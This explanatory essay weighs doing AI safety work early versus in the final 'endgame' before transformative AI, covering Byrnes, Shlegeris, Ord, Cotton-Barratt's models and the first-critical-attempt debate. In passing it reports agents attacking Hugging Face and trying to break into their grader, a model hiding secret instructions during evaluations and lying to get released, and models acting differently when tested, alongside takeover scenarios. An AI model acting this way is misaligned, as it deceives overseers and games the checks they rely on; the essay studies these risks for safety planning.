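# Endgame safety: making the last stage before transformative AI safer, and the arguments against relying on it

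## What is endgame safety, and where does the idea come from?

Endgame safety is AI safety work done in the last stage before AI transforms the world, when developers are building the most dangerous systems or already running them. The name comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who published it in January 2023 and disclaimed any originality. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) applies the name to whatever safety work people "couldn't or didn't do ahead of time" and so must do in the last moments before, or even after, somebody starts experimenting with algorithms that could get irreversibly out of control. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

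Byrnes's simplest example is checking an AGI's source code for bugs. Any line might contain a mistake, and a cosmic ray might flip a bit while the program is running. Somebody should work out what would happen in each case and write tests for it, but nobody can do that before the code exists, which Byrnes does not expect until the endgame. He thinks larger issues will also have to wait, because people will notice some important facts about AGI only while they are building it.

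"Couldn't" covers work such as testing finished code, which has to come late, while "didn't" covers work such as a theory of how AI systems learn to deceive their developers, which might have come years earlier but which nobody has finished by the endgame. Byrnes also describes a conversation he sometimes has, in which a fellow safety researcher asks how he thinks AGI will work. He declines to answer because a correct answer might bring AGI sooner, and the researcher protests that the answer would help with safety. Byrnes thinks this researcher is trying to do endgame safety now, and should find something else to do until the missing knowledge comes out by itself. Work therefore counts as endgame safety mainly because of the knowledge it requires, and only secondarily because of when it is done.

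### The terms the idea depends on

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *AI 2027* (2025), a forecasting scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, predicts that the impact of superhuman AI will exceed that of the industrial revolution within a decade. AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effects, so it need not arrive at the same time as transformative AI. For example, a narrower system could be transformative if it sped up science enough, even if it couldn't do most people's jobs.

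People use "AGI" loosely, which makes it harder to say when the endgame starts. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives even odds that it arrives by 2034. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and former grantmaker in AI safety, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, yet eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the coming decade. When Cotra asked how both could be true, some of them fell back on a much looser definition, saying that we more or less have AGI already. AGI in that looser sense could arrive without any endgame, so the strict sense is more useful here.

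Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that doesn't pursue this is misaligned. The worst fear about the endgame is a misaligned system too capable for people to stop.

Takeoff is the period of fast progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People usually expect it to be fast because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next. The length of takeoff largely determines how much safety work people can do during it. Cotra's default guess is about twelve months from the automation of AI research to an uncontrollable superintelligence. She thinks that is too short and would like ten years or more. If takeoff lasted only days or weeks, she says, people would probably not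 notice it in time, and hardly any safety work could be done during it.

### From "crunch time" to "endgame"

People discussed this stage under other names before calling it the endgame. In 2021 Eli Tyre, writing on the forum LessWrong, reported that some people were claiming most alignment work would happen in the final few years or months before the deadline. They usually said this to argue that present research was valuable chiefly because it would make later, more critical research possible. Tyre did not defend the claim, but asked what would follow if it were true. In that case, the job in 2021 would mostly be to equip whoever would be working in the crucial period, and advancing the research would be only one way to do that. Tyre's suggestions included providing access to the most capable models and finding out how much rest a researcher needs.

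Tyre called this period "final crunch time", to distinguish it from "crunch time" meaning the present century, and expected the work to change during it. Tyre thought alignment research in 2021 was abstract for two reasons. Some researchers believed that patching a visible failure only drives a system towards failures nobody can recognise, so they wanted a theory almost as rigorous as a proof. The second reason was that nobody had powerful systems to experiment on. Researchers would have them in final crunch time, and Tyre suspected that the theory might then come out of tinkering, as it often has in engineering.

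Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked out a fuller scheme in 2023 while planning his career. In the early game, which ended in 2022, interest in AI was not yet mainstream. In the midgame, it is mainstream, but companies don't expect the systems they are building to be transformative, and alignment research is largely practice. In the endgame, companies believe they are building models that will very soon be transformative and that might try to take over. He planned for four more years of midgame, less than his median estimate, and three years of endgame, about what he expected. Counting from 2023, the endgame would start in 2027 and end around 2030.

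The division mattered to Shlegeris because much of his daily work would stop making sense once the endgame began. By then it might be too late for blue-sky research into new techniques. Researchers who had spent the midgame constructing artificial examples of misaligned AI could look for alarming behaviour in the real models instead. He would probably want to work inside an AI company, or close to one. He thought the plan should use techniques whose ingredients already existed, because nobody should count on fundamentally new ideas in those three years, except perhaps if AI systems did most of the thinking. Some hard questions would remain that experiments could not easily settle, such as how a particular model might be misaligned without anyone noticing.

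Still, he gave the endgame only a small share of his time in 2023. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into succeeding at midgame research and another 20% into learning things with no immediate use. Some of the midgame work would become useful only late anyway. Suppose a company lets AI systems make a huge number of decisions and can review only one in a thousand. Someone who had spent four years studying how to choose which one to review would then be a very good hire. In a talk that year, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, Shlegeris reasoned backwards in a similar way, asking what he would want to try if powerful AI came very soon and using the answer to set research priorities.

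Byrnes and Shlegeris define the start of the endgame differently. Shlegeris's definition depends on what the companies believe they are building, and Byrnes's on what the algorithms can do, so if a company misjudged its own model, the endgame could have begun by one definition and not the other. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested the moment when AI systems can do half of the research work of 2022. Cotra uses the term "crunch time" for roughly the point at which AI has automated all or almost all research at the leading company. Byrnes grants that there is a continuum and that the endgame might already have begun when he wrote, but says his argument doesn't depend on where it starts. That seems fair for an argument about kinds of work, but an unclear boundary is more of a problem for someone like Shlegeris, who plans to change what he does when the endgame begins.

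Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI endgame* develops the comparison with board games that the word "endgame" suggests. Near the end of a game, players see their position more clearly and can calculate the consequences of a move instead of relying on rules of thumb. AI companies might likewise come to see who is ahead and by how many months, how much a small advantage is worth, and how large the risks are. Actions that made little sense before could then become worthwhile. For example, a company about to deploy a powerful model could demonstrate to its rivals that it had one, and ask them to be partly transparent in return. Even a pause might become attractive to companies that had strong reasons to refuse it earlier.

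It is doubtful that this clarity will come. People replying to Stein-Perlman pointed out that new abilities may keep appearing unpredictably as models grow, or that progress may depend on insights nobody can foresee. They also pointed out that wars and elections, which are perhaps closer comparisons, do not obviously get clearer towards the end. He answered that he was only asking people to plan for the possibility. He also faulted the name because it invites people to think of the companies as opponents in a board game, when the most useful actions of the period may be cooperative. He thought "crunch time" was probably better, except that people often use it to mean that the stakes are high, without implying that anyone sees more clearly.

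### Three claims that people run together

People who argue about the endgame tend to conflate three claims: that some safety work is only possible late, that late work deserves most of the resources, and that the main task today is to prepare for the late stage. Someone can accept any one of these without accepting the other two.

That some work has to wait is close to common ground. Byrnes says so outright and doubts that anyone denies it. Kaj Sotala (2022), in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, came to it through experience. Sotala had given up research on AI strategy because each paper rested on assumptions about what AGI would look like, and if a single one failed the whole paper might be worthless. The discussion under Sotala's post supplied a cleaner case than source code: nobody could have studied the inner workings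 of InceptionV1, a network that recognises images, before somebody had trained it. (Sotala went on to argue for advancing AI capabilities sooner, so as to have longer to study them. Byrnes rejects that step.)

People disagree about how much alignment work has to wait for more capable AI. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares was troubled by how many researchers seemed to believe that nobody can do alignment until they have an AGI to work with. One commenter there defended a weaker version, that researchers need a system of a certain capability before they can learn certain things from it. For example, people cannot make sense of the features that a small network learns from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those that a deep network learns from a large collection of photographs. This is decent evidence for the weaker version. If that version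 is right, problems become workable one after another as AI improves, and many will be workable well before the endgame. Another commenter, replying to Byrnes, argued that if machine learning had stayed at its 2007 level for fifty years, alignment research would eventually have run out of useful work, but that the field in 2023 was very far from that point.

The economist Robin Hanson has defended the claim that late work deserves most of the resources. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, since people would know more later and the resources had other uses meanwhile. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he added that detailed knowledge of how a system does concrete tasks has usually been key to controlling it, and that money put into investments now will pay for far more analysis later than it could buy today.

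Hanson's case, though, depends on his expectation that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, with many competing suppliers whose systems improve gradually, and with most problems getting attention as they appear. In such a world, waiting would do little harm. He asks why early work on control would be especially valuable if AI does not advance in unusually large jumps. He does not have a final sprint in mind, so his conclusion does not automatically hold for someone who does. Byrnes expects a sprint and rejects the case for waiting, because researchers in the endgame will know more but have far less time. The case for waiting also depends on the resource, since a foundation can save its money for ten years but researchers cannot save their working time for later.

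Cotra's advice for the present leans towards the remaining claim, that preparation should come first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she accepts that a foundation might one day spend most of its budget on AI labour instead of salaries, and might need to do so very fast. But she adds that funders "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all". The host's summary, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026), lists work with long lead times that she would do first, such as stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics or making the idea of a treaty between the United States and China familiar. These preparations for the late stage take money and years of work now, so they compete with the saving that Hanson advises, even though the case for each rests on the later period mattering a great deal.

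Byrnes partly agrees. He says people should obviously plan for both early and late work, and he sees training people who can help in the endgame as a benefit of doing safety research today. But he also points to many open alignment problems that researchers can work on now, and he thinks solving them would be useful in its own right.

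## Why might safety work done late be worth more than work done early?

Late safety work may be worth more mainly because researchers will by then be able to study systems close to the dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses this argument to explain why he now wants a slowdown but saw little sense in one in 2023. He recalls that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to work on their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine". He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

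In one recent example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack had nothing to do with the agents' task, and they also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei describes agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Nobody could have studied this behavior in 2023, because no model then was capable of it.

The comparison with bacteria goes too far, though. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, describes an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024. Researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. By MIRI's account, the model kept them secret during evaluations and also calculated, incompetently, when to lie so that the company would release it. So people were already learning something about deception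 from the models of 2023, even if they can learn much more now.

Working systems also let researchers find out quickly that an idea is wrong. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Without such feedback, a company can only practise for more capable systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that the company at first withheld for fear of malicious use. OpenAI then expected AGI to arrive in one sudden step, so it practised by treating GPT-2 far more cautiously than the model's abilities seemed to require. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and developers can learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

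Early researchers also risk working on designs that nobody ends up building. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a more general version of this point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that AI was not the main danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. He thought that specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

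It can be hard to tell which work was wasted, even afterwards. Amodei has criticised early alignment theory for a "hidden assumption" that AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, which today's chatbots do not seem to do. But a commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of one of his earlier essays, replied that this was a conclusion theorists had argued for carefully. If they turn out to be right about superintelligence, the behaviour of chatbots does not show that their work was wasted.

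Finally, late work will probably have more money and people behind it, and perhaps AI labour too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* cites an estimate that funding linked to effective altruism, a movement that pays for much AI safety work, grew by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. But each extra researcher adds less as the field becomes more crowded, which weakens the case for waiting. Money saved for later can also disappear. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper names, collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it. The paper concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

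### What the theory of timing recommends

Ord thinks some kinds of work are worth more when done early, so he does not conclude that people should simply wait. Finding out that a whole field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before the field has gone far. Training done at the start of a career is useful for longer. Money and movements can grow in the meantime, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He adds that some research is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another, but he is least sure about this consideration.

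Ord therefore advises building up flexible resources early, such as money, influence and skilled people, and doing most of the research on particular risks later. Nearsightedness does little to reduce the value of flexible resources, because people can use them on whatever problem turns out to matter. He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns the field academic respect, or keeps a movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

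Ord was writing for a long horizon, relying on a survey of experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from recruiting and choosing a direction, to accumulating flexible resources, to specialist technical work. By this reasoning, someone who gives even odds of AGI by 2034, as Scott Alexander does, should already have moved on to the technical work. Nearsightedness also gives little reason to hold research back for the last few months. Ord says it is obvious that nobody should hoard research labour until the last possible year.

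Owen Cotton-Barratt, a colleague at Oxford, then raised a reason for early research that Ord had missed, and Ord added it in a postscript. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each hour of work will have mattered more. People who hedge against an early arrival should therefore do more research now than the probabilities alone would justify.

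*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort they put in. On that assumption, going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the work.

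He applies this to two cases, AI that arrives before about 2035 ("soon") and AI that arrives in the fifty years after that ("later"). The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios:

(chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total effort on later ÷ total effort on soon)

His colleagues' median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable, even though they thought that case less than a quarter as likely. The middle ratio reflects nearsightedness, which favours work on the closer risk.

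A second model assumes that work today attracts more work later, at an exponential rate. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and the amount of work already done. With the median estimates, the value of work on the earlier case relative to the later one is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

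These numbers are rough, because each ratio is based on only five to eight guesses, all from one institute. In the first model, taking the lowest guess for every ratio gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. The first ratio has probably also risen a great deal since 2015. If "soon" is now as likely as "later", and nothing else has changed, the median answer rises from 3.3 to 15. Cotton-Barratt's modest conclusion holds up better than the numbers do. He concludes that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so both deserve some work. Ord has since come to a similar view in *Broad Timelines*, which argues that nobody can pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this matters most for the portfolio of work that people take on together.

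### Dividing a budget

The same reasoning applies to the choice between working before the endgame and working during it. Suppose a funder has a fixed budget to divide between early effort, E, and late effort, L. Early effort has a value of ln E, the natural logarithm of E. Late effort is three times as productive, for the reasons above, and has a value of 3 ln L. But there is only a 50% chance that the late period is usable at all. Takeoff might be too fast, for instance, or the leading company might refuse to slow down. The expected value is then

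ln E + 0.5 × 3 ln L = ln E + 1.5 ln L.

At the best split, an extra pound adds the same value whether it is spent early or late. Otherwise, the funder could do better by moving it. With E spent early and L spent late, an extra pound adds 1/E early or 1.5/L late. These are equal when L = 1.5E, which means spending 40% of the budget early and 60% late.

If the chance that the late period is usable is p, the late share is 3p ÷ (1 + 3p):

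| Chance that the late period is usable | Early share | Late share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 23% |
| 25% | 57% | 43% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 75% | 31% | 69% |
| 100% | 25% | 75% |

The early and late shares are equal when the chance of the late period is one in three. Even a funder who is certain of the late period spends a quarter of the budget early, because the first early projects are much better than the last late ones. Without diminishing returns, there would be no reason to split the budget. If the value were E + 1.5L, the funder should save everything for the late period, or spend everything early if the chance fell below one in three.

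Moderate mistakes do little harm in this model. Suppose the true chance of the late period is 50%, but the funder feels certain of it and spends 25% of the budget early and 75% late. That is only as bad as losing about 5% of the budget. Spending 10% early and 90% late is as bad as losing about 27%. So the funder does not need a precise probability, but does need to avoid spending nearly everything in one period.

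The example treats early and late work as independent, but early work may make late work more productive or make the late period more likely to be usable. Either effect would raise the share of spending that should go to early work. Returns on savings would increase the money available for late work, but they would not change the split in this model, because multiplying L by a fixed factor only adds a constant to its logarithm. The model also assumes, rather than shows, that both periods should get some spending, because the logarithm makes zero effort in either period infinitely bad.

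### The safety tax

The example also gives the late period a single value, but the need for safety work probably changes as AI becomes more capable. Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) describes this with a curve that shows the "safety tax" at each level of capability. The tax is the amount people must have invested in safety to avert the danger, divided by the amount they have invested in capability. At a tax of 10%, a developer who spends $1 billion on capability needs to spend $100 million on safety.

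The shape of the curve depends on the problem. Once engineers had invented error-correcting codes, they could keep using them against noisy signals with little effort, so the tax on that problem fell and stayed low. Computer security needs continuing work because each new kind of infrastructure gives attackers new openings. Most technologies probably combine the two, with some large problems that people solve once and a smaller amount of work that continues forever.

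Cotton-Barratt expects the required ratio of safety to capability investment to typically peak in the middle of a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because the research is finished. In between, people have to pay for both the precautions and the research at once. He thinks the height of the peak matters most. The world could easily manage a peak of 0.1%, but developers would need very serious coordination if safety needed a thousand times as much investment as capability. Long peaks are harder to manage than short ones, and sudden peaks are harder than gradual ones because nearly all new work might have to go into safety for a while just after a jump in capability.

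For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. This is plausible because systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent base of power, and by the time of strong superintelligence, much of the general theory of how to supervise cleverer systems should exist. The tax would then be highest during takeoff, which supports reserving a lot of effort for that period. But there is also a reason to start early, because the peak comes partly from unfinished safety research. *Safety tax functions* allows that there might be no peak if people completed that research early enough.

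Nobody has measured this curve for AI, and there may be more than one. Spending more on safety lowers the risk without removing it, so Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. The curves lie close together for a well-understood technology, but they may be far apart for AI because people have little idea how hard the problem is. He also notes that the simple version leaves out the order of the work, including the fact that some safety research cannot usefully begin until AI reaches a certain level.

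### Do the lessons carry over?

The case for late work assumes that what researchers learn from the last systems they can control will still hold for the first system they cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think this is very unlikely to work. They object that researchers must succeed on the first critical attempt, meaning the first one in which failure would remove the chance to try again, as it would if a misaligned superintelligence killed everyone. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) contrasts this with ordinary science, in which researchers can usually try as often as they like. Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) argues that the book's argument is still unsettled in three places.

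Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) develops the objection through engineering failures. The engineers of Viking 1, a probe that landed on Mars, had sensibly designed it to accept software updates by radio so that they could correct mistakes. In November 1982 they sent an update for the battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Corrections depended on that antenna, so they could not undo the mistake and lost the probe for good.

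NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics well, but no test on the ground could reproduce those eleven months.

Yudkowsky thinks the step to superintelligence is much larger than a spacecraft's step from a test chamber to space, and that engineers understand AI far less well than NASA understood space. Any experiment that people can survive must use systems that could not take over, and a capable system may be able to tell that it can't take over. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

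He also argues that gradual change does not solve this. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes one unit after another, but France could not learn from the first unit and rebuild its fortifications before the next arrived. However, the analogy is limited evidence about the odds of success because, as one commenter pointed out, one side often wins a war even though both sides get only one attempt.

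Other researchers accept that there will be a first critical attempt but expect to learn more before it. In replies to Yudkowsky's earlier writing, Paul Christiano expected a lot of useful feedback from trial and error, and Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted by Transformer, thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, because new models cost too much for any one of them to give its owner a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied that people can learn something from weaker systems, and that the question is whether they can learn enough. That seems right, but the dispute is then about how much people can learn, and the historical examples cannot establish how much will carry over from one AI system to the next.

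Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), depends on a more hopeful assumption, "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If so, developers can test their safeguards on each generation and prepare for the next few steps instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI. The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, are confined to narrow skills, and do not take a model from useless to reliable in a single step.

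The evidence for smooth progress is decent. In one study, researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Large jumps also seem to be rare in the history of other technologies. But an error of 20 points is large if the ability is dangerous. These studies also measure what a model can do, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about what it will choose to do once it has a real chance to take over, and that could change abruptly even if the model's abilities improve smoothly.

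The assumption is also limited because it concerns inputs rather than calendar time. If AI systems took over the research, a year's progress might take a month without breaking the assumption, and Shah and colleagues accept that AI would then have to help with the safety work too. The plan covers only systems up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. Cotton-Barratt's peak lies beyond that level. When OpenAI adopted a similar view, MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* asked what "continuous" meant and told the company to take responsibility for proving the assumptions behind its plan.

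If lessons carry over, dangerous behaviour should appear first in clumsy and survivable forms, and a safeguard that works on one generation should need only modest repairs for the next. If Yudkowsky is right, test results might keep improving until a system had a real opportunity, and then the safeguards would fail. Good results today are only weak evidence against him. Researchers can still check milder versions of his prediction, such as that safeguards will break on a stronger model, or that models will behave differently when they recognise a test.

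The Hugging Face attack fits both views. It was a survivable failure that people could learn from, as continuity would suggest. But Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm that is no better aligned could take over much of the internet, leaving little time to apply the lesson.

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to early experiments, and probably more strongly, since the models of 2023 were further from superintelligence than the models of the endgame will be. The objection is therefore not by itself a reason to move money from late experiments to early ones. Early theory might do better, but MIRI says that people could test such a theory only once in the conditions that matter. MIRI wants superintelligence to be delayed instead, and thinks aligning it could easily take several generations of researchers.

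## What is lost by leaving safety work to the end, or by hurrying towards it?

Leaving safety work to the end loses time that extra money and staff may not make up for. Byrnes argues this in *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, in response to the claim that funders should move resources from today's safety research to later work because late researchers will know much more about AGI. He agrees that they will know more, and says they will probably have prototypes to test. But they will also be in a severe hurry, because if they hold their system back, somebody less careful will probably deploy one.

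He also criticizes the related argument that people should make the endgame come as soon as possible because so much important work can only happen then. He calls both arguments bad but discusses a more sensible version of each.

### Work that extra people cannot shorten

Hiring a hundred times as many people seldom makes a project go a hundred times faster. Byrnes thinks this is especially true of conceptual research, in which people have to work out what the problem is before they can test solutions. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* repeats two of Nate Soares's examples of such work, Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. A thousand physicists could not have produced Einstein's theory in a week, because each step depended on understanding the one before.

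In a simple model from Soares, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so a larger field would finish them sooner. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 consecutive years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If somebody brings it two years closer, the serial projects cannot finish in time, even if that person also completes the other 900 person-years of work. The numbers are invented, and 25 years is extremely long for a single line of thought, but the model shows why a count of person-years can mislead.

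Soares has also noticed that skilled newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research directions, so four times as many researchers do not finish in a quarter of the time. This may partly be because the field is young and has not settled on its methods. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also describes a general limit. A second factory makes as many goods as the first, whereas a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only as far as somebody can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Better tools can raise this limit. The article's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power well.

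Good ideas also need time to win agreement. Byrnes points to evolution and plate tectonics, which became fully accepted only as stubborn opponents died and a new generation replaced them. He adds that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and Jeff Hawkins, who develops theories of the brain, have rejected basic arguments about AI safety for years, despite hearing good replies. A commenter objected that Hawkins has reasons for his view, and Byrnes answered that he had rebutted them at length. An outsider could take the disagreement as a sign that the safety arguments are weaker than Byrnes thinks. Whoever is right, a plan that needs such people to agree cannot count on persuading them within a few months.

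Byrnes also points out that if safety requires complex software, somebody has to design, build, test and repair it. He adds that a programme that hires very fast ends up with less competent people, or with people who first need long training, and that early research helps by training some of them in advance. One reply to Sotala in 2022 said that organisers of AI safety courses needed time to improve them, students needed time to complete them, and graduates then needed time to build careers.

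### What a head start is worth

Suppose a safety programme would take a team of fixed size ten years. Three of those years are serial work, which extra researchers cannot speed up, and the other seven are work that can be divided perfectly among more people. If the programme gets a hundred times as many researchers in the endgame, the divisible part takes 7 ÷ 100 = 0.07 years, or under four weeks, but the serial part still takes three years. The total is 3.07 years, and no number of researchers could bring it below three.

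Suppose a small group does 2.1 years of the serial work before the endgame. Only 0.9 serial years remain, and the total time the programme needs during the endgame falls to 0.97 years. If the endgame lasts about twelve months, which is Cotra's guess for the time between automated AI research and an uncontrollable superintelligence, the programme finishes just in time. Without the head start, it would finish about two years late.

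The best reply is that many of the new researchers may be AI systems, which could think faster than people as well as add to the workforce. Suppose the hundredfold increase consists of ten times as many workers, each thinking ten times as fast. The divisible part still takes 0.07 years, but the serial part falls from 3 years to 0.3. Without a head start, the programme then takes 0.37 years, or a little over four months. The same head start would reduce that to 0.16 years, saving about eleven weeks, a tenth of the 2.1 years it saved before.

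This is a serious problem for Byrnes's first example, since conceptual research is mostly thinking. The history of early theory also weakens the example. Before OpenAI released the large language model GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and they worked mainly on theory and philosophical arguments. MIRI has since said that its efforts from those years failed. So a funder cannot assume that paying for two years of early thinking will shorten the serial part by two years.

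Some serial work, however, does not consist of thinking. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves over six months of ordinary use have to wait six months. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) emphasise that democratic institutions need time to deliberate before they pass laws, and that a culture needs time to adjust to a new technology. A race makes this harder because competitors keep secrets that the public would need for a proper debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might help people deliberate, but doubt that progress in machine learning could by itself produce, say, an agreement between the United States and China that removes the reason for the loser of the race to start a war.

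Suppose one of the three serial years is slow in this way and the other two are spent thinking. With the fast AI systems and no head start, the programme takes 1 + 0.2 + 0.07 = 1.27 years. The benefit of the head start now depends on how the early group uses it.

| Who does the late work | Years needed with no head start | Years needed after 2.1 serial years of early work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many people | 3.07 | 0.97 |
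| AI, ten times as fast and ten times as many; all serial work is thinking | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| The same AI; one serial year cannot go faster; early group does the thinking first | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| The same AI; one serial year cannot go faster; early group does the slow year first | 1.27 | 0.16 |

If the early group does the thinking first, 0.97 years remain, and nearly all of that is waiting. If the group does the year of slow work first, the AI systems can finish the rest in about two months. The group may not be free to choose, because a long experiment or a law may depend on theory that has to be worked out first. When it can choose, the best early work is work that faster thinking would not speed up later, such as long experiments, new institutions and agreements between people who distrust each other.

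The example also assumes that the length of the endgame is fixed, which favours late work. AI systems that speed up safety research will probably speed up capability research too, so the time available may shrink along with the time needed. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks AI help is very important because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow. But he adds in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that AI systems would still need enough time to do the research.

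### Choosing a design, and repairing one

Early findings can also change which kind of AI people build, and this benefit depends less on how fast anybody thinks. Byrnes argues that once developers know a concrete route to AGI and have nearly finished it, a safer approach could hardly catch up. A commenter on Sotala's post gave the example of a developer who tries to produce AGI by simulating evolution in a rich environment. If this worked, the result would probably be opaque and hard to align. Researchers might be able to add tools for inspecting it afterwards, but the work on simulated evolution would have taught them little about how to do so. A warning about this would be much more useful before anybody had built the simulator than afterwards. In the same discussion, Byrnes called research that informs such choices the most valuable kind of alignment work.

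Much of this opportunity has probably passed, since the leading companies have all built on large language models. Smaller choices remain, such as whether a model reasons in words that people can read. But Byrnes's argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, at least if the present approach leads all the way to AGI.

The case for late work also tends to assume that researchers who can see a failure will be able to fix it. Byrnes imagines someone who has the code of an early AGI and can repeatedly make it deceive people. That person may still have no idea how to stop the deception, or may find an apparent solution that only hides the problem.

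Suppose a company discovers that its model lies, and trains it until it passes a test for lying. The model might pass because it has become honest or because it has learned to lie in ways the test misses, and its score would be the same either way. Sotala describes the general problem that people can only reward answers that look good to them. Those answers tend to be correct at first, but strong enough pressure to look good will eventually produce answers that look good and are wrong. One commenter replied that this argument proves too much, because people also reward each other for seeming friendly, and yet many people really are friendly. That is a fair objection to the claim that such training must produce a liar, but it does not help a company that has a few weeks to find out which kind of model it has trained.

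Byrnes adds that the right fix might be to throw out the whole approach and start again, which there would be no time to do in the endgame. Developers who find a failure early can try a patch, check whether it works on the next model, and abandon it if it doesn't.

### Would it help if the endgame came sooner?

Byrnes argues that the value of late work is no reason to hurry towards the endgame, asking "what's the rush?" The endgame will come anyway, and people can do the late work then. Bringing it forward by five years, without changing anything else about it, would have the same effect as putting every alignment and strategy researcher to sleep for five years. It would be better to let them work during those years and in the endgame as well.

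One commenter gave a different reason for hurrying towards the endgame. Researchers who worry that their ideas might speed up AGI cannot discuss them freely, and the commenter argued that nobody solves an engineering problem under censorship. The important secrets will be public in the endgame, so the commenter suggested working as if it had already begun. Byrnes replied, as he does to colleagues who ask him how AGI will work, that somebody will publish such secrets sooner or later and that researchers have other useful work until then. If a company such as DeepMind instead discovers a key fact about AGI and keeps it secret, its safety team can use that fact, and will have more time to do so because rivals do not know it.

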